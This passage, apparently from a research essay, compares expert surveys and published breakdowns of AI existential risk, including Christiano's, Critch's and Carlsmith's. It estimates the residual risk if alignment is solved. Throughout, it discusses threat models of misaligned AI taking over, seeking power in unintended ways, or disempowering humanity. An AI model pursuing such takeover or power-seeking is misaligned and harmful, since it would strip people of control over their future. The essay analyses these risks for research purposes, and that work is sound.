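Respondents also disagreed about what the ten thousand researchers would do with their results. One, who answered 15% and 30%, assumed they would hand a blueprint to other people, who may not follow it. If the researchers instead built the first AGI themselves, thinking carefully for 200 years about how to make it safe, this respondent's answer to the research question would rise to about 30%, matching the other answer.

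Such an effort is also hard to imagine except in a more careful world. A respondent who answered 25% and 30% reasoned that a civilisation willing to pause everything for a huge research project must also be willing to give up some competitiveness, and that this willingness would itself remove most of the risk. Another, who answered 20% to both questions, expected a world that worked so hard on safety to work much harder on governance and ethics too, and wasn't sure how to allow for this. Bensinger had told people to hold everything else fixed. Anyone who let governance improve would have credited the research with preventing catastrophes that better governance prevented.

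Respondents also assumed research efforts of different sizes. One, who answered 50% and 70%, imagined alignment research going "much better" than it does now, rather than an ideal effort by all of civilisation. Another, who answered 60% and 80%, said the first number might be higher if technical research included philosophy and social science.

### What deployers want

The phrase "wanted/intended" in the misalignment question could refer to intent alignment or value alignment. A respondent who answered 80% and 70% said a lot depended on whether it refers to people's current values or their values after some process of reflection. Another, who answered 15% and 50%, included futures in which human preferences are so incoherent that an AI can only shape them into something arbitrary and then satisfy them. An AI in such a future might do everything its users ask, so someone thinking of intent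 alignment wouldn't call it misaligned.

Four people gave or described a second answer based on a different reading of a question. Their beliefs about AI presumably stayed the same, so the difference between the two answers comes from the wording.

| Original answers (research, misalignment) | Alternative reading | Revised answer | Change in the gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15%, 30% | The researchers build the first AGI instead of handing over a blueprint | Research: about 30% | 15 to about 0 |
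| 10%, 50% | Misalignment excludes failures that happen only because AI isn't advanced enough | Misalignment: about 15% | 40 to 5 |
| 48%, 56% | Misalignment means acting against deployers' intentions, even where those are bad | Misalignment: about 38% | 8 to −10 |
| 98%, 96% | A catastrophe doesn't count as unintended if the deployers didn't care what happened | Misalignment: about 85% | −2 to −13 |

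One respondent's misalignment estimate fell by more than two thirds when they stopped including futures in which nobody develops AI advanced enough to bring about a near-ideal outcome. In those futures, AI doesn't do what people want only because it lacks the ability.

"Drastically less" was ambiguous too. The respondent who twice answered 20% noted that the phrase could describe the destruction of the world or a wonderful future that might have been far better. They compromised between a higher figure for the broad reading and a lower one for the narrow reading. Readers who discussed the results disagreed about whether losing 10% of the future's value would count as "drastically less" or whether most of it would have to be lost.

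The comments can't show how common each assumption was. Many respondents left none, and Bensinger noticed that those who gave high probabilities were more likely to leave substantive ones.

### Supposing that a catastrophe has happened

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely each of several scenarios was to be the cause (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). Seventy-five replied. The condition they were given had nothing to do with solving alignment.

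Three of the scenarios involved misaligned AI. In one, a single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. In another, several systems that accidentally learned to seek influence during training cause a catastrophic failure once they are capable enough. In the third, AI pursues goals that are easy to measure, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future. The other two named scenarios were deliberate misuse of AI and a war made worse by AI. The median probability for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other scenarios" it was 20%.

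The median respondent gave the three misalignment scenarios 50% in total, so about half of the catastrophes would have some other cause. The 50% is a share of catastrophes rather than the chance of one after alignment is solved, and the residual risk is large only if the total risk is large. Answers to the same survey's question about total risk had a median of 10% and a mean of 23%. If the total risk is 10% and half of it comes from misalignment, the chance of a catastrophe from some other cause is 5%. Excluding the futures that misalignment ruins gives a residual risk of 0.05/0.95, or about 5%. With a total risk of 23%, the same calculation gives 0.115/0.885, or 13%.

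Both results are rough, because they come from combining averages of answers to separate questions and assuming that "other scenarios" didn't involve misalignment. Respondents also disagreed widely. For every scenario, at least one gave a probability of 70% or more. Clarke and colleagues asked respondents how confident they were, on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as they would be about the odds for a fair die). The median was 2.

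For another question about total risk, respondents had to suppose that people aligned with longtermism, effective altruism or rationality would put no more money or work into AI safety and governance. This condition removes that work instead of supposing that it has succeeded.

### Naming a loss of control

The AI Impacts surveys are much larger. Katja Grace led four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues answered questions about progress and risk. Some of them estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and each of these respondents saw one of three wordings of the question.

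| Cause named in the question | 2022 mean | 2022 median | 2023 mean | 2023 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | Not asked | Not asked | 14.4% | 5% |

None of the questions was conditional on alignment being solved. The residual risk also can't be estimated by taking the risk from AI advances and subtracting the part due to a loss of control. For 2023, this gives 16.2% − 19.4%, or −3.2%, which can't be a probability. A catastrophe caused by people's inability to control advanced AI is also caused by AI advances, so it can't be more likely than a catastrophe caused by AI advances in general.

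Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted themselves. But chance probably doesn't explain the 2023 result, because the difference is about 2.7 times its standard error and went the same way in 2022. Perhaps naming a cause made a catastrophe easier to imagine. Some people may also have read the question as telling them to assume that humans can't control AI, which is the opposite of assuming that alignment is solved, and then estimated how likely extinction would be.

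Another question included a condition only about capability. Respondents assumed that machines would at some point be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 9% to extremely bad long-run outcomes, such as human extinction. Grace and colleagues also asked about a version of the alignment problem in which an advanced AI gives you exactly what you ask for instead of what you want. More than half of respondents called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. Grace and colleagues did not ask how much risk would remain once it was solved.

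Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the survey and later regretted it, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism. Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. A single estimate of total risk may be enough for that purpose, but van Erven's objection matters more for residual risk, because you can't tell from such an estimate how much of the danger solving alignment would remove.

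The results of the 2024 round came out in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10% for the general question about AI advances, double the 2023 median. Across all three wordings, the mean was 18.2%, and 26% of respondents gave a probability of at least 25%. These combined figures mix answers about AI in general with answers about a loss of control.

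The same respondents also rated how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Portfolio reports that between 69% and 72% considered several dangers from people's use of AI worthy of substantial or extreme concern, including dangerous groups making engineered viruses and authoritarian rulers controlling their populations. The figure was 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Many researchers are therefore worried about problems that intent alignment would leave in place. Grace and colleagues pointed out about the earlier round that a scenario can be concerning because it is likely or because it would be especially bad. The ratings don't distinguish the two, so they are not estimates of residual risk.

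### AI safety leaders in 2026

In February 2026, a survey ahead of the Summit on Existential Security asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the mean was 34.1% and the median was 25%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%.

The question included no condition on alignment and didn't mention AI, so a nuclear war or a pandemic unrelated to AI would count. Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment is. One wouldn't count a future without humans as we know them if people's considered preferences still had a major influence. Another put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment considerably more likely, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Anyone comparing the 34.1% with an estimate of existential catastrophe from AI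 would have to remove the other causes and any disempowerment that leaves the future going well.

Respondents' answers about resources revealed more about what they expected alignment to leave unsolved. Forty-three of the 59 wanted the community to put more effort into preventing people from using AI to take over, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On average they wanted slightly less effort on takeover by misaligned AI. Attendees who wrote memos for the event broadly agreed that risks from aligned AI could matter as much as alignment.

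This doesn't show that they thought a human takeover was more likely. The question was where to direct additional resources, and a smaller risk can deserve more additional resources if hardly anyone is working on it. One attendee guessed that misaligned AI already receives ten to a hundred times as much money and labour as AI-enabled concentration of power.

A critic also objected that the organisers had chosen people with similar views and recommended memos that promoted work on human takeover. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, and that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were most prominent.

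### Surveys that suppose other kinds of safety work

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk under two scenarios, business as usual and pragmatic mitigations. They counted harm as catastrophic if, for instance, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. Under business as usual, they put the probability of catastrophic harm over the next five years at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks.

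With mitigations, the probability remained above 10% for five groups of risks, including dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and the centralisation of power. It was above 5% for all 24. Since the experts considered both scenarios, their answers show how much difference they expected the mitigations to make. But the mitigations are not a solution to alignment, and most harms of this size would be much less severe than an existential catastrophe.

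The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and experienced forecasters and tracks their accuracy, set a much higher threshold. In late spring 2026, it asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. A threshold based on deaths makes it easier to tell whether the catastrophe has happened, but it excludes a bloodless coup or a gradual loss of human influence.

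### How wording and self-selection change the numbers

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing and selection effects among the limitations of expert surveys. Framing can greatly change estimates of small probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked the question. Participants who first saw the odds of other unlikely events gave much lower estimates. AI researchers may be less easily influenced by framing.

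The available answers can have a similar effect. Clarke and colleagues asked respondents to pick the total risk from a list of probabilities, with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%. Respondents may have taken this to mean that low answers were more normal. Bensinger let respondents write any number, and their mean estimate for misalignment alone was 40%, compared with the 23% that Clarke and colleagues found for all kinds of AI catastrophe combined.

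The two surveys also reached different people, even though their lists of organisations overlapped. In one survey, five of the 27 respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI, compared with one of 43 in the other. The five MIRI respondents gave a mean estimate of 80% for misalignment, while the six at OpenAI gave about 21%. Bensinger added that people who knew he considered AI very risky might have adjusted their answers towards his.

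Self-selection is a bigger problem at public events. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers. Much of the difference may come from who chose to attend, but the audience also answered more than two years later, picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and read a version of the question that added the word "unimpeded". Some may have taken that word to mean AI development without safeguards.

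Large surveys can suffer from self-selection too. Only 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted in 2023 took part, and the response rate for the 2024 round was 10%. Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of the 2023 respondents gave extinction or severe disempowerment a probability of at least 10%. If researchers that worried were three times as likely to reply as everyone else, the 41% among respondents would correspond to only about 19% of those invited. A reader of the 2022 results thought such a large effect was implausible, because the invitation had described the survey as being about progress in AI. Portfolio adds that the 2024 sample probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues the survey drew its names from.

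In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the risk from unsolved technical problems above 10%. The share in his later survey was lower. Of the 19 technical and strategy researchers who named one of those organisations, 11 (58%) gave a figure above 10% on the research question.

The pessimism of MIRI's five respondents has little effect on the gap between the answers to his two questions. Without them, the mean answer for misalignment falls from 40% to 35%, but the average gap is still 10 points. One person who answered 20% and 90% has a larger effect and accounts for about a sixth of the average gap. Without that person, the gap would be about 9 points.

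## Published breakdowns and models, restated on one condition

Several people have published separate probabilities for an AI takeover and for other AI catastrophes. From these you can calculate the residual risk given no takeover, even if the author never stated it, using the same division as with the hundred futures. Most published breakdowns can't be restated for the other two readings of "solved", because few authors estimate the probability that a working method exists or that the systems in use are aligned.

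The division works only if no future counts as both a takeover and another catastrophe. Each restated figure still depends on what its author counts as a catastrophe and the period the author chose, so two figures restated on the same condition can measure different things.

### Christiano's 46%

In 2023, Paul Christiano put the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. By powerful he meant capable enough to make human labour obsolete. Young (2023), in *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, reproduces the parts of the estimate:

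- 15%: AI systems that humans build take over.
- 7%: those systems don't take over, but they build smarter ones and a takeover happens later.
- 9%: most humans die for some other reason, such as a more destructive war or terrorism.
- 15%: humanity ruins its future in another way, for example by driving itself crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments.

Takeovers make up 22% and the other catastrophes 24%. With no takeover, the residual risk is 24/78, or about 31%.

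Christiano's breakdown also allows a weaker condition, in which the systems that humans build don't take over but their successors might. This removes the 15% and keeps the 7%, so the residual risk is 31/85, or about 36%. That is five or six points higher than under the stronger condition, because the solution covers only the first generations of powerful AI. The difference could be smaller if those systems were properly aligned, because the 7% also includes futures in which they refrained from taking over for some other reason and had no interest in making their successors safe.

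Christiano asked readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. The restated figure is less stable than his own numbers because it depends on the difference between two of them. If his takeover estimate stayed at 22% while the total moved between 33% and 66%, the residual risk would move between 14% and 56%. He also wrote that only the 15% for systems built by humans was really related to his day job, and that he had thought about the other questions only in passing. The 24% that determines the residual risk falls under those other questions, so he was less willing to vouch for it than for the 15%.

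One reader of Young's post objected to dividing all futures into good ones and irreversibly bad ones. If AI kept an immortal dictator in power for a thousand years, after which he mellowed or lost power, that future would be neither good nor irreversibly bad. If Christiano left such cases out of his 46%, the restated 31% leaves them out too.

### Critch and the slow route to extinction

In 2024, the AI researcher Andrew Critch estimated an 85% chance that AI would lead to human extinction by 2050. He gave 35% to humanity losing control of one of the first few AGI systems in a way that kills everyone. He gave another 50% to what he called industrial dehumanization, in which people gradually hand the economy to machines until it no longer supports human life. The last people might die from pollution, a shortage of resources or war.

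The remaining risk is 50/65, or about 77%. Critch confirmed in a reply to a reader that the two parts don't overlap. If a loss of control led to industrial dehumanization, he would count that outcome in the 35%.

Critch expected 80% of the risk from industrial dehumanization to fall between 2030 and 2040. The post correctly gives this as 40%, which is 80% of 50%, but a passage he quoted in the same reply gives 44%, which is 80% of 55%. Using 55% would make the total 90% and the residual risk 85%. Since he also puts humanity's chance of survival at 15%, he must have meant 50%.

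Critch doesn't think obedient AI would reduce the 50% much, because the systems might do exactly what their owners ask, and some of those owners would accept machines as humanity's successors. Based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he thought more than 1% of AI developers felt this way, and perhaps as many as 10%. His 77% is therefore one of the few restated figures that would change little if the condition were "every system is intent-aligned" instead of "no takeover".

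The conversations are reasonable evidence that some developers hold this view, but they don't show that a small minority could bring about everyone's death within 25 years. A commenter pointed out that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose extinction. The hard part would be getting them to agree that it was happening and that a particular policy would stop it, and AI might help with both. Critch's scenario requires them to fail at this for a decade or more while the evidence accumulates. That is possible, but a 50% probability seems high.

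Critch's figure also depends heavily on what he counts as a takeover. A forecaster who counted any permanent loss of human influence to AI as a takeover would put all 85% in that category, leaving only the 15% of futures in which humanity survives. The residual risk would then fall from 77% to zero.

### Three lower estimates

In 2022 Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, put the chance of an AI existential catastrophe at 38% if somebody developed AGI by 2070. The group attributed roughly four fifths of its overall estimate of AI risk to takeover. If that proportion applies to the 38%, takeover accounts for about 30% and other catastrophes for about 8%. The residual risk, given that no takeover happens, is then around 11% (8% divided by 70%).

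An entry in a 2023 Open Philanthropy essay contest argued that catastrophes that don't involve a loss of control deserve about as much attention as those that do. It too assumed AGI by 2070, and it separated recoverable catastrophes from unrecoverable ones.

| | Loss of control | No loss of control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
| Recoverable | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
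| Total | 9.1% | 16.9% | 26.0% |

Excluding the existential losses of control gives a residual risk of 6.0/94.3, or about 6%. Excluding the recoverable ones as well raises it slightly, to 6.6%.

The entrants derived these numbers from other estimates. They took the 26% from forecasts on Metaculus, adjusted for the chance that AGI arrives by 2070. They then divided the catastrophes using a tree of four questions: whether competition is intense, whether AI capabilities take off quickly, whether one AGI dominates or several coexist, and whether the AGI is aligned. Finally, they judged how often each branch involves a loss of control and how often humanity would recover. They thought humanity would recover from about two thirds of the catastrophes without a loss of control, but from only a little over a third of those with one.

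The tree has branches for aligned AGI, but it doesn't give the risk of catastrophe if AGI is aligned, which is a stricter condition than "no takeover". Multiplying the probabilities along those branches shows that about 36% of the catastrophes happen with an aligned AGI. Like the answers that Clarke and colleagues collected, this is a share of catastrophes. To get the risk given alignment, you also need to know how often AGI is aligned in all futures, and the tree leaves out the good ones.

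The risk given alignment depends a good deal on the missing number, the share of futures with AGI in which it is aligned. Catastrophes with an aligned AGI happen in about 9% of all futures with AGI (36% of 26%). The risk given alignment is therefore about 19% if AGI is aligned in half of those futures, and about 12% if it is aligned in 80% of them. More than half of all the catastrophes in the model are recoverable, so the existential risk would be smaller.

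A blogger who reviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025 gave the lowest estimate of takeover, a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. The reviewer put the chance that people use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at about 8%. If misaligned AI does not kill or disempower everyone, the residual risk is 8/97.4, or about 8%.

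The reviewer also broke down the 2.6% figure, which separates futures with aligned systems from those that merely avoid a takeover. In 10 of 100 futures, developers never build artificial superintelligence. Of the other 90, current methods prevent catastrophic misalignment in 63, and better methods prevent it in another 19. That leaves about eight futures with a misaligned superintelligence. In nearly five of these, people see it attempt something terrible and shut it down. In fewer than one, it cannot take over, and in 2.6 it does.

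There is no takeover in about 97 futures, but only 82 of those contain an aligned superintelligence. The review doesn't specify how the eight other catastrophes are divided between those 82 futures and the remaining 15 or so. If all eight happen in the 82 futures where people have an aligned superintelligence to misuse, the risk given alignment is 8/82, or about 10%. If some happen in the other futures, the risk is lower.

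### A forecast in which little changes

In *AMA* (2023), Peter Wildeford, who co-founded the research group Rethink Priorities, gave a breakdown for the state of the world at the end of 2100. He called it very tentative.

| World in 2100 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Broadly like today, with no existential disaster and no explosive economic growth | 73% |
| A rogue AI rules, and humans survive | 9% |
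| Good for humans, but with some other moral disaster, such as widespread abuse of digital minds | 6% |
| Aligned AI and a really great future | 5% |
| A dictatorship rules with the help of AI | 4% |
| A rogue AI has killed everyone | 1% |
| Humans are extinct for some other reason | 2% |

Rogue AI accounts for 10%, which leaves 90%. Counting only the dictatorship as an AI catastrophe gives a residual risk of 4/90, or about 4%. The 2% for other kinds of extinction includes nuclear war and pandemics as well as other AI scenarios. Counting all of it raises the residual risk to about 7%, and adding the moral disasters raises it to about 13%.

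But 73 of those 90 futures look much like the present, and they may include few with very powerful AI. People who ask how dangerous the world would be after researchers solved alignment normally picture a world with such AI. Excluding the 73 leaves 17 futures. Six of these (35%) end in dictatorship or extinction, and another six contain a moral disaster, which brings the total to 71%. The forecast supports a residual risk of anything from 4% to 71%, depending on whether the condition includes the arrival of transformative AI and whether harm to digital minds counts.

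Wildeford also gave a 28% chance of an existential risk within a hundred years of what he called minimal menace AI, if somebody produced it by 2070. That condition does require dangerous AI to exist, but he didn't divide the 28% between rogue AI and other causes, so it can't be restated.

### Two estimates with unclear categories

A reader who responded to Christiano's post assigned 24% to takeover, 36% to things turning out fine and 33% to outcomes that wouldn't fit any category, which leaves 7% for a catastrophe caused by misuse. With takeover excluded, the residual risk is 7/76, or 9%, if the unclassified outcomes all go well, and 40/76, or 53%, if they all go badly. Leaving out the unclassified outcomes as well gives 7/43, or about 16%.

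This reader also gave a 60% chance that alignment would be solved before a takeover. The published totals match a calculation in which, of 100 futures that fit the categories, ten end in a misuse catastrophe and the other 90 split 60/40 into 54 that go well and 36 takeovers. Excluding the takeovers leaves 64 futures, ten of them misuse catastrophes, which gives the 16%. But some of those ten presumably happen in worlds that were heading for a takeover anyway. If misuse is equally likely in both kinds of world, six of the ten are among the 60 futures in which researchers were going to solve alignment first, so the risk there is 6/60, or 10%. The same beliefs would therefore imply a misuse risk of 16% if there is no takeover and 10% if alignment is solved in time.

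In an online debate about gradual disempowerment, another commenter put about 40% on gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power or the loss of democracy. The same person put 20% on a takeover by scheming AI systems, which safety measures would reduce to perhaps 10%. If the outcomes don't overlap, the residual risk given no such takeover is 40/90, or 44%. The 40% probably includes outcomes that most of the other forecasters wouldn't count, such as a country losing its democracy and regaining it decades later.

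### The restated figures together

The table uses the narrowest reading of each author's categories that still includes every outcome they treated as a catastrophe. It gives a range for Wildeford, whose categories don't make clear which reading that is.

| Estimate | Outcome | Period | Takeover | Other catastrophe | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety, 2022 | Existential catastrophe | Not given, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 30% | 8% | 11% |
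| Christiano, 2023 | Irreversibly worse future | Ten years after powerful AI | 22% | 24% | 31% |
| Reader of Christiano's post | "Doom" from takeover or misuse | Not given | 24% | 7%, plus 33% unclassified | 9–53% |
| Contest entry, 2023 | Unrecoverable catastrophe | Not given, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Wildeford, 2023 | Extinction, dictatorship, perhaps moral disaster | To 2100 | 10% | 4–12% | 4–13% |
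| Critch, 2024 | Extinction | To 2050 | 35% | 50% | 77% |
| Book reviewer, 2025 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | "Near future" for other catastrophes | 2.6% | 8% | 8% |
| Commenter on gradual disempowerment | Includes the loss of democracy | Not given | 10% | 40% | 44% |

None of the full breakdowns is from 2026. In a discussion that year, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%, but he gave no figure for other catastrophes, so his residual risk can't be calculated. Each percentage point of risk from other catastrophes would add about 1.5 points to it, because it would be divided by 0.65, the probability of no takeover.

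The older estimates also come from a time when AI was much less capable. Samotsvety made its forecast before ChatGPT came out, and Wildeford thought in 2023 that the world of 2100 would probably look familiar. Either might give a quite different answer now.

### How much of the spread is disagreement

Some of the difference between 6% and 77% comes from which outcomes the estimates count. Christiano's 31% includes dystopias and unwise commitments that leave people alive. Counting only the 9% in which most humans die gives 9/78, or about 12%, which is close to Samotsvety's figure and not far above those of the book reviewer and the contest entry. Those three count some outcomes that people survive, so the comparison isn't exact, but Christiano's estimate is less of an outlier than it looks in the table.

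Critch was already counting only extinction, the narrowest outcome, so the same adjustment leaves his estimate at 77% and widens the gap between him and Christiano from a factor of 2.5 to more than six. Their estimates also cover different periods, but because Critch expects AGI within a few years, both cover at most roughly the first two decades of powerful AI. They seem to disagree about whether an economy run by obedient machines would keep feeding people.

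Shlegeris and Critch probably disagree about takeovers as well. Shlegeris said he mostly agreed with an analysis by another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who put the chance of human extinction at about 25% if AI takes over. Critch can't share that view, because his 35% chance of extinction through loss of control would then require a 140% chance of losing control. He must expect takeovers to be deadlier than Greenblatt does, and far deadlier unless he expects them in nearly every future. Removing Critch's 35% removes only the fatal losses of control, so some of the 65 futures out of 100 that remain may contain an AI takeover that people survive.

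The choice of outcome affects some people's totals much more than others'. A commenter compared Christiano with Vitalik Buterin, who had put his probability of doom at about 12% and of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. Early extinction therefore makes up at least three quarters of Buterin's total. For Christiano the share is at most 43%, because he gave a 20% probability to most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI and 46% to an irreversibly worse future.

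In 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill gave very different estimates under two definitions of the risk. He estimated a less than 1% chance of an event by 2100 that prevents life from Earth ever spreading to the stars, but a more than 50% chance of an event that meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilisation. He thinks that an AI that disempowered humanity would still settle space, and that the human species would probably survive, since keeping it alive would take a tiny fraction of the solar system's resources. Under the first definition, then, a takeover is hardly a catastrophe, and solving alignment would barely reduce the risk. The second definition includes events that make the future better, so the higher figure isn't a probability of catastrophe.

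Some authors estimate lost value instead of the probability of an event. According to *Why AI risk might be solved without additional*, Christiano earlier estimated that AI risk reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%. This doesn't have to conflict with his 46%, because a future can be irreversibly worse and still keep most of its value. Comparing the two estimates requires an assumption about how much value each outcome loses. Suppose that, among Christiano's 78 futures without takeover, the nine with mass death lose all their value and the 15 other failures lose half. The expected loss is then (9 + 7.5) / 78, or 21%, compared with the 31% chance that something goes irreversibly wrong.

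"No takeover" is also a weaker condition than "aligned". It includes futures without powerful AI, which dominate Wildeford's forecast, and futures in which people catch a misaligned system in time, which make up about five of the reviewer's hundred. Such futures can be safer or more dangerous than those with aligned AI. Nobody can use superintelligence to seize a country if it doesn't exist, but people who have just shut down a hostile system also lack a trustworthy one to help them deal with the next threat. Restating every estimate on "no takeover" makes the arithmetic comparable, but it doesn't show how much risk a forecaster would expect with aligned AI if they never gave that estimate.

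### Carlsmith's six premises

Other authors have estimated AI risk with a model in which alignment is one step of an argument. In 2021, Carlsmith broke the risk from power-seeking AI into six premises about the period up to 2070. They concern systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand the power they could gain. He gave each premise a probability, assuming that the earlier ones were true:

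1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
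6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplied together, these give about 5%, the estimate in Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. He raised it to more than 10% a year later, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*.

If alignment turns out not to be especially hard, the third premise is false, so the probability that all six premises hold is zero. This does not mean that the residual risk is zero, for two reasons.

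Carlsmith's model covers only power-seeking by AI. None of its six premises covers a terrorist who uses an obedient system to make a virus, or a general who uses one to seize the state. Carlsmith left these cases out of the product of the premises' probabilities, but that isn't evidence that he thought them unlikely.

Some takeovers could also happen even though a premise is false. A commenter on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* quoted Carlsmith as saying that he would add perhaps a percentage point or two to cover all misaligned, power-seeking AI. Suppose all of this added risk came from worlds where people have reason to build the systems and alignment isn't much harder than the alternative. Those worlds have a probability of 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.60, or about 31%, so the risk of takeover within them would be between 3% and 6%. That is an upper limit, since some of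 the added risk may come from worlds where another premise fails.

The third premise can also remain true after alignment is solved. It compares the difficulty of building safe and unsafe systems, so it still holds if somebody finds a method that works but is very hard to use. If developers use the method anyway, the fourth premise fails, because the deployed systems don't seek power. If they don't use it, but people contain the resulting systems, the fifth fails. An easy method, aligned systems and the absence of a takeover therefore enter the model at different points, and anyone using it to estimate the remaining risk has to choose which of them counts as solving alignment.

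If the condition is only that researchers know a method, and the method is difficult enough to use that the third premise holds, then the last three premises give a takeover risk of 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 25%. This may be too high, since Carlsmith chose his probabilities for worlds in which nobody might have a method. Still, if someone says only that alignment is solved, his model could give any risk from zero to about 25%.

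The contest entrants noted that reviewers of Carlsmith's report used the same framework but reached totals about six orders of magnitude apart. So breaking an estimate into steps doesn't by itself bring people's estimates closer together. It does show which step they disagree about, which is more useful than a single number for finding a condition.

### Alignment as one of four safety layers

Cappelen and colleagues instead ask how humanity might survive. They describe four ways, and catastrophe happens only if all four fail. To calculate the risk, they take the four in order, with alignment third, and ask how likely each is to work if the earlier ones have failed.

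If each of the four layers has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have, the risk is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If the alignment layer were certain to fail, the other three would leave a risk of 12.5%, so alignment halves the risk. But if it were certain to work, the risk would be zero, whatever the other layers' chances of failing.

The zero follows from the definition. Cappelen and colleagues count the alignment layer as working when extremely powerful AI systems don't destroy humanity because their goals prevent it, so no catastrophe caused by such systems can remain. The definition resembles "no takeover" in this respect, but it excludes more, since a system with such goals would presumably also refuse a terrorist's order to destroy humanity. It does less to rule out lesser harms, such as an AI-supported dictatorship that leaves people much of their personal freedom, but their account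 of survival doesn't count those as catastrophes.

Their period of a few thousand years makes the condition extremely strict. If systems behaved well for a century and then wiped people out, the layer would have failed. The authors also expect alignment to be hard to achieve, because powerful systems would compete with people for scarce resources and would have reason to resist human control. A residual risk of zero is little comfort if the condition is unlikely to be met.

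Cappelen and colleagues built their model to estimate the total chance of destruction, so none of this is a flaw in it. To get a residual risk from it, one could replace their alignment layer with intent alignment and add a fifth layer for whether the people in charge of obedient systems avoid destroying humanity. If that layer had a 10% chance of failing, the residual risk in a world with powerful, intent-aligned AI would be 10%. The hard part would then be choosing that number, which the original four layers don't help with.

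### What each author specified

The last table shows, for each estimate and model, whether the author answered the four questions about a solution. "Stated" means the author gave an answer, "implied" means a reader can infer one from the categories or reasoning, and "absent" means the author gave no answer and a reader can't infer one. The answers often concern alignment in general, since most authors weren't trying to describe a world that had solved it.

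Cost is the least specified of the four. Only Carlsmith's estimate includes a comparison between safe and unsafe systems, though the commenter on gradual disempowerment worried that developers would trade alignment for performance. The two models are more specific than most of the forecasts, because an author who makes alignment a step in an argument has to define it.

| Estimate or model | Aligned to what | Which systems, for how long | At what cost | Who uses it |
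|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | Absent | Implied: AGI developed by 2070 | Absent | Absent |
| Christiano | Absent | Stated: separates systems built by humans from their successors | Absent | Implied: developers make realistic efforts to prevent takeover |
| Reader of Christiano's post | Absent | Absent | Absent | Implied: the odds depend on deployment decisions |
| Contest entry | Implied: people can use a controlled AGI to do harm | Implied: AGI developed by 2070 | Implied: competition makes misalignment more likely | Implied: one AGI may dominate or several may coexist |
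| Wildeford | Implied: "aligned AI" appears only in the great future | Period stated (to 2100), systems absent | Absent | Absent |
| Critch | Stated: obedience, which he considers insufficient | Stated: the first few AGI systems, then the economy they run | Absent | Stated: includes people who accept human extinction |
| Book reviewer | Stated: a superintelligence that doesn't kill or disempower everyone | Systems implied (the first superintelligence), period absent | Absent | Absent |
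| Commenter on gradual disempowerment | Stated: the systems' creators | Absent | Implied: developers may give up alignment for performance | Implied: developers under competitive pressure |
| Carlsmith | Stated: no unintended power-seeking | Stated: deployed systems up to 2070 | Stated: compares the difficulty of safe and unsafe systems | Implied: whoever deploys the systems |
| Cappelen and colleagues | Stated: goals that prevent the destruction of humanity | Stated: extremely powerful systems, over a few thousand years | Absent | Implied: everyone with an extremely powerful system |

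## How to write an estimate whose condition can be checked

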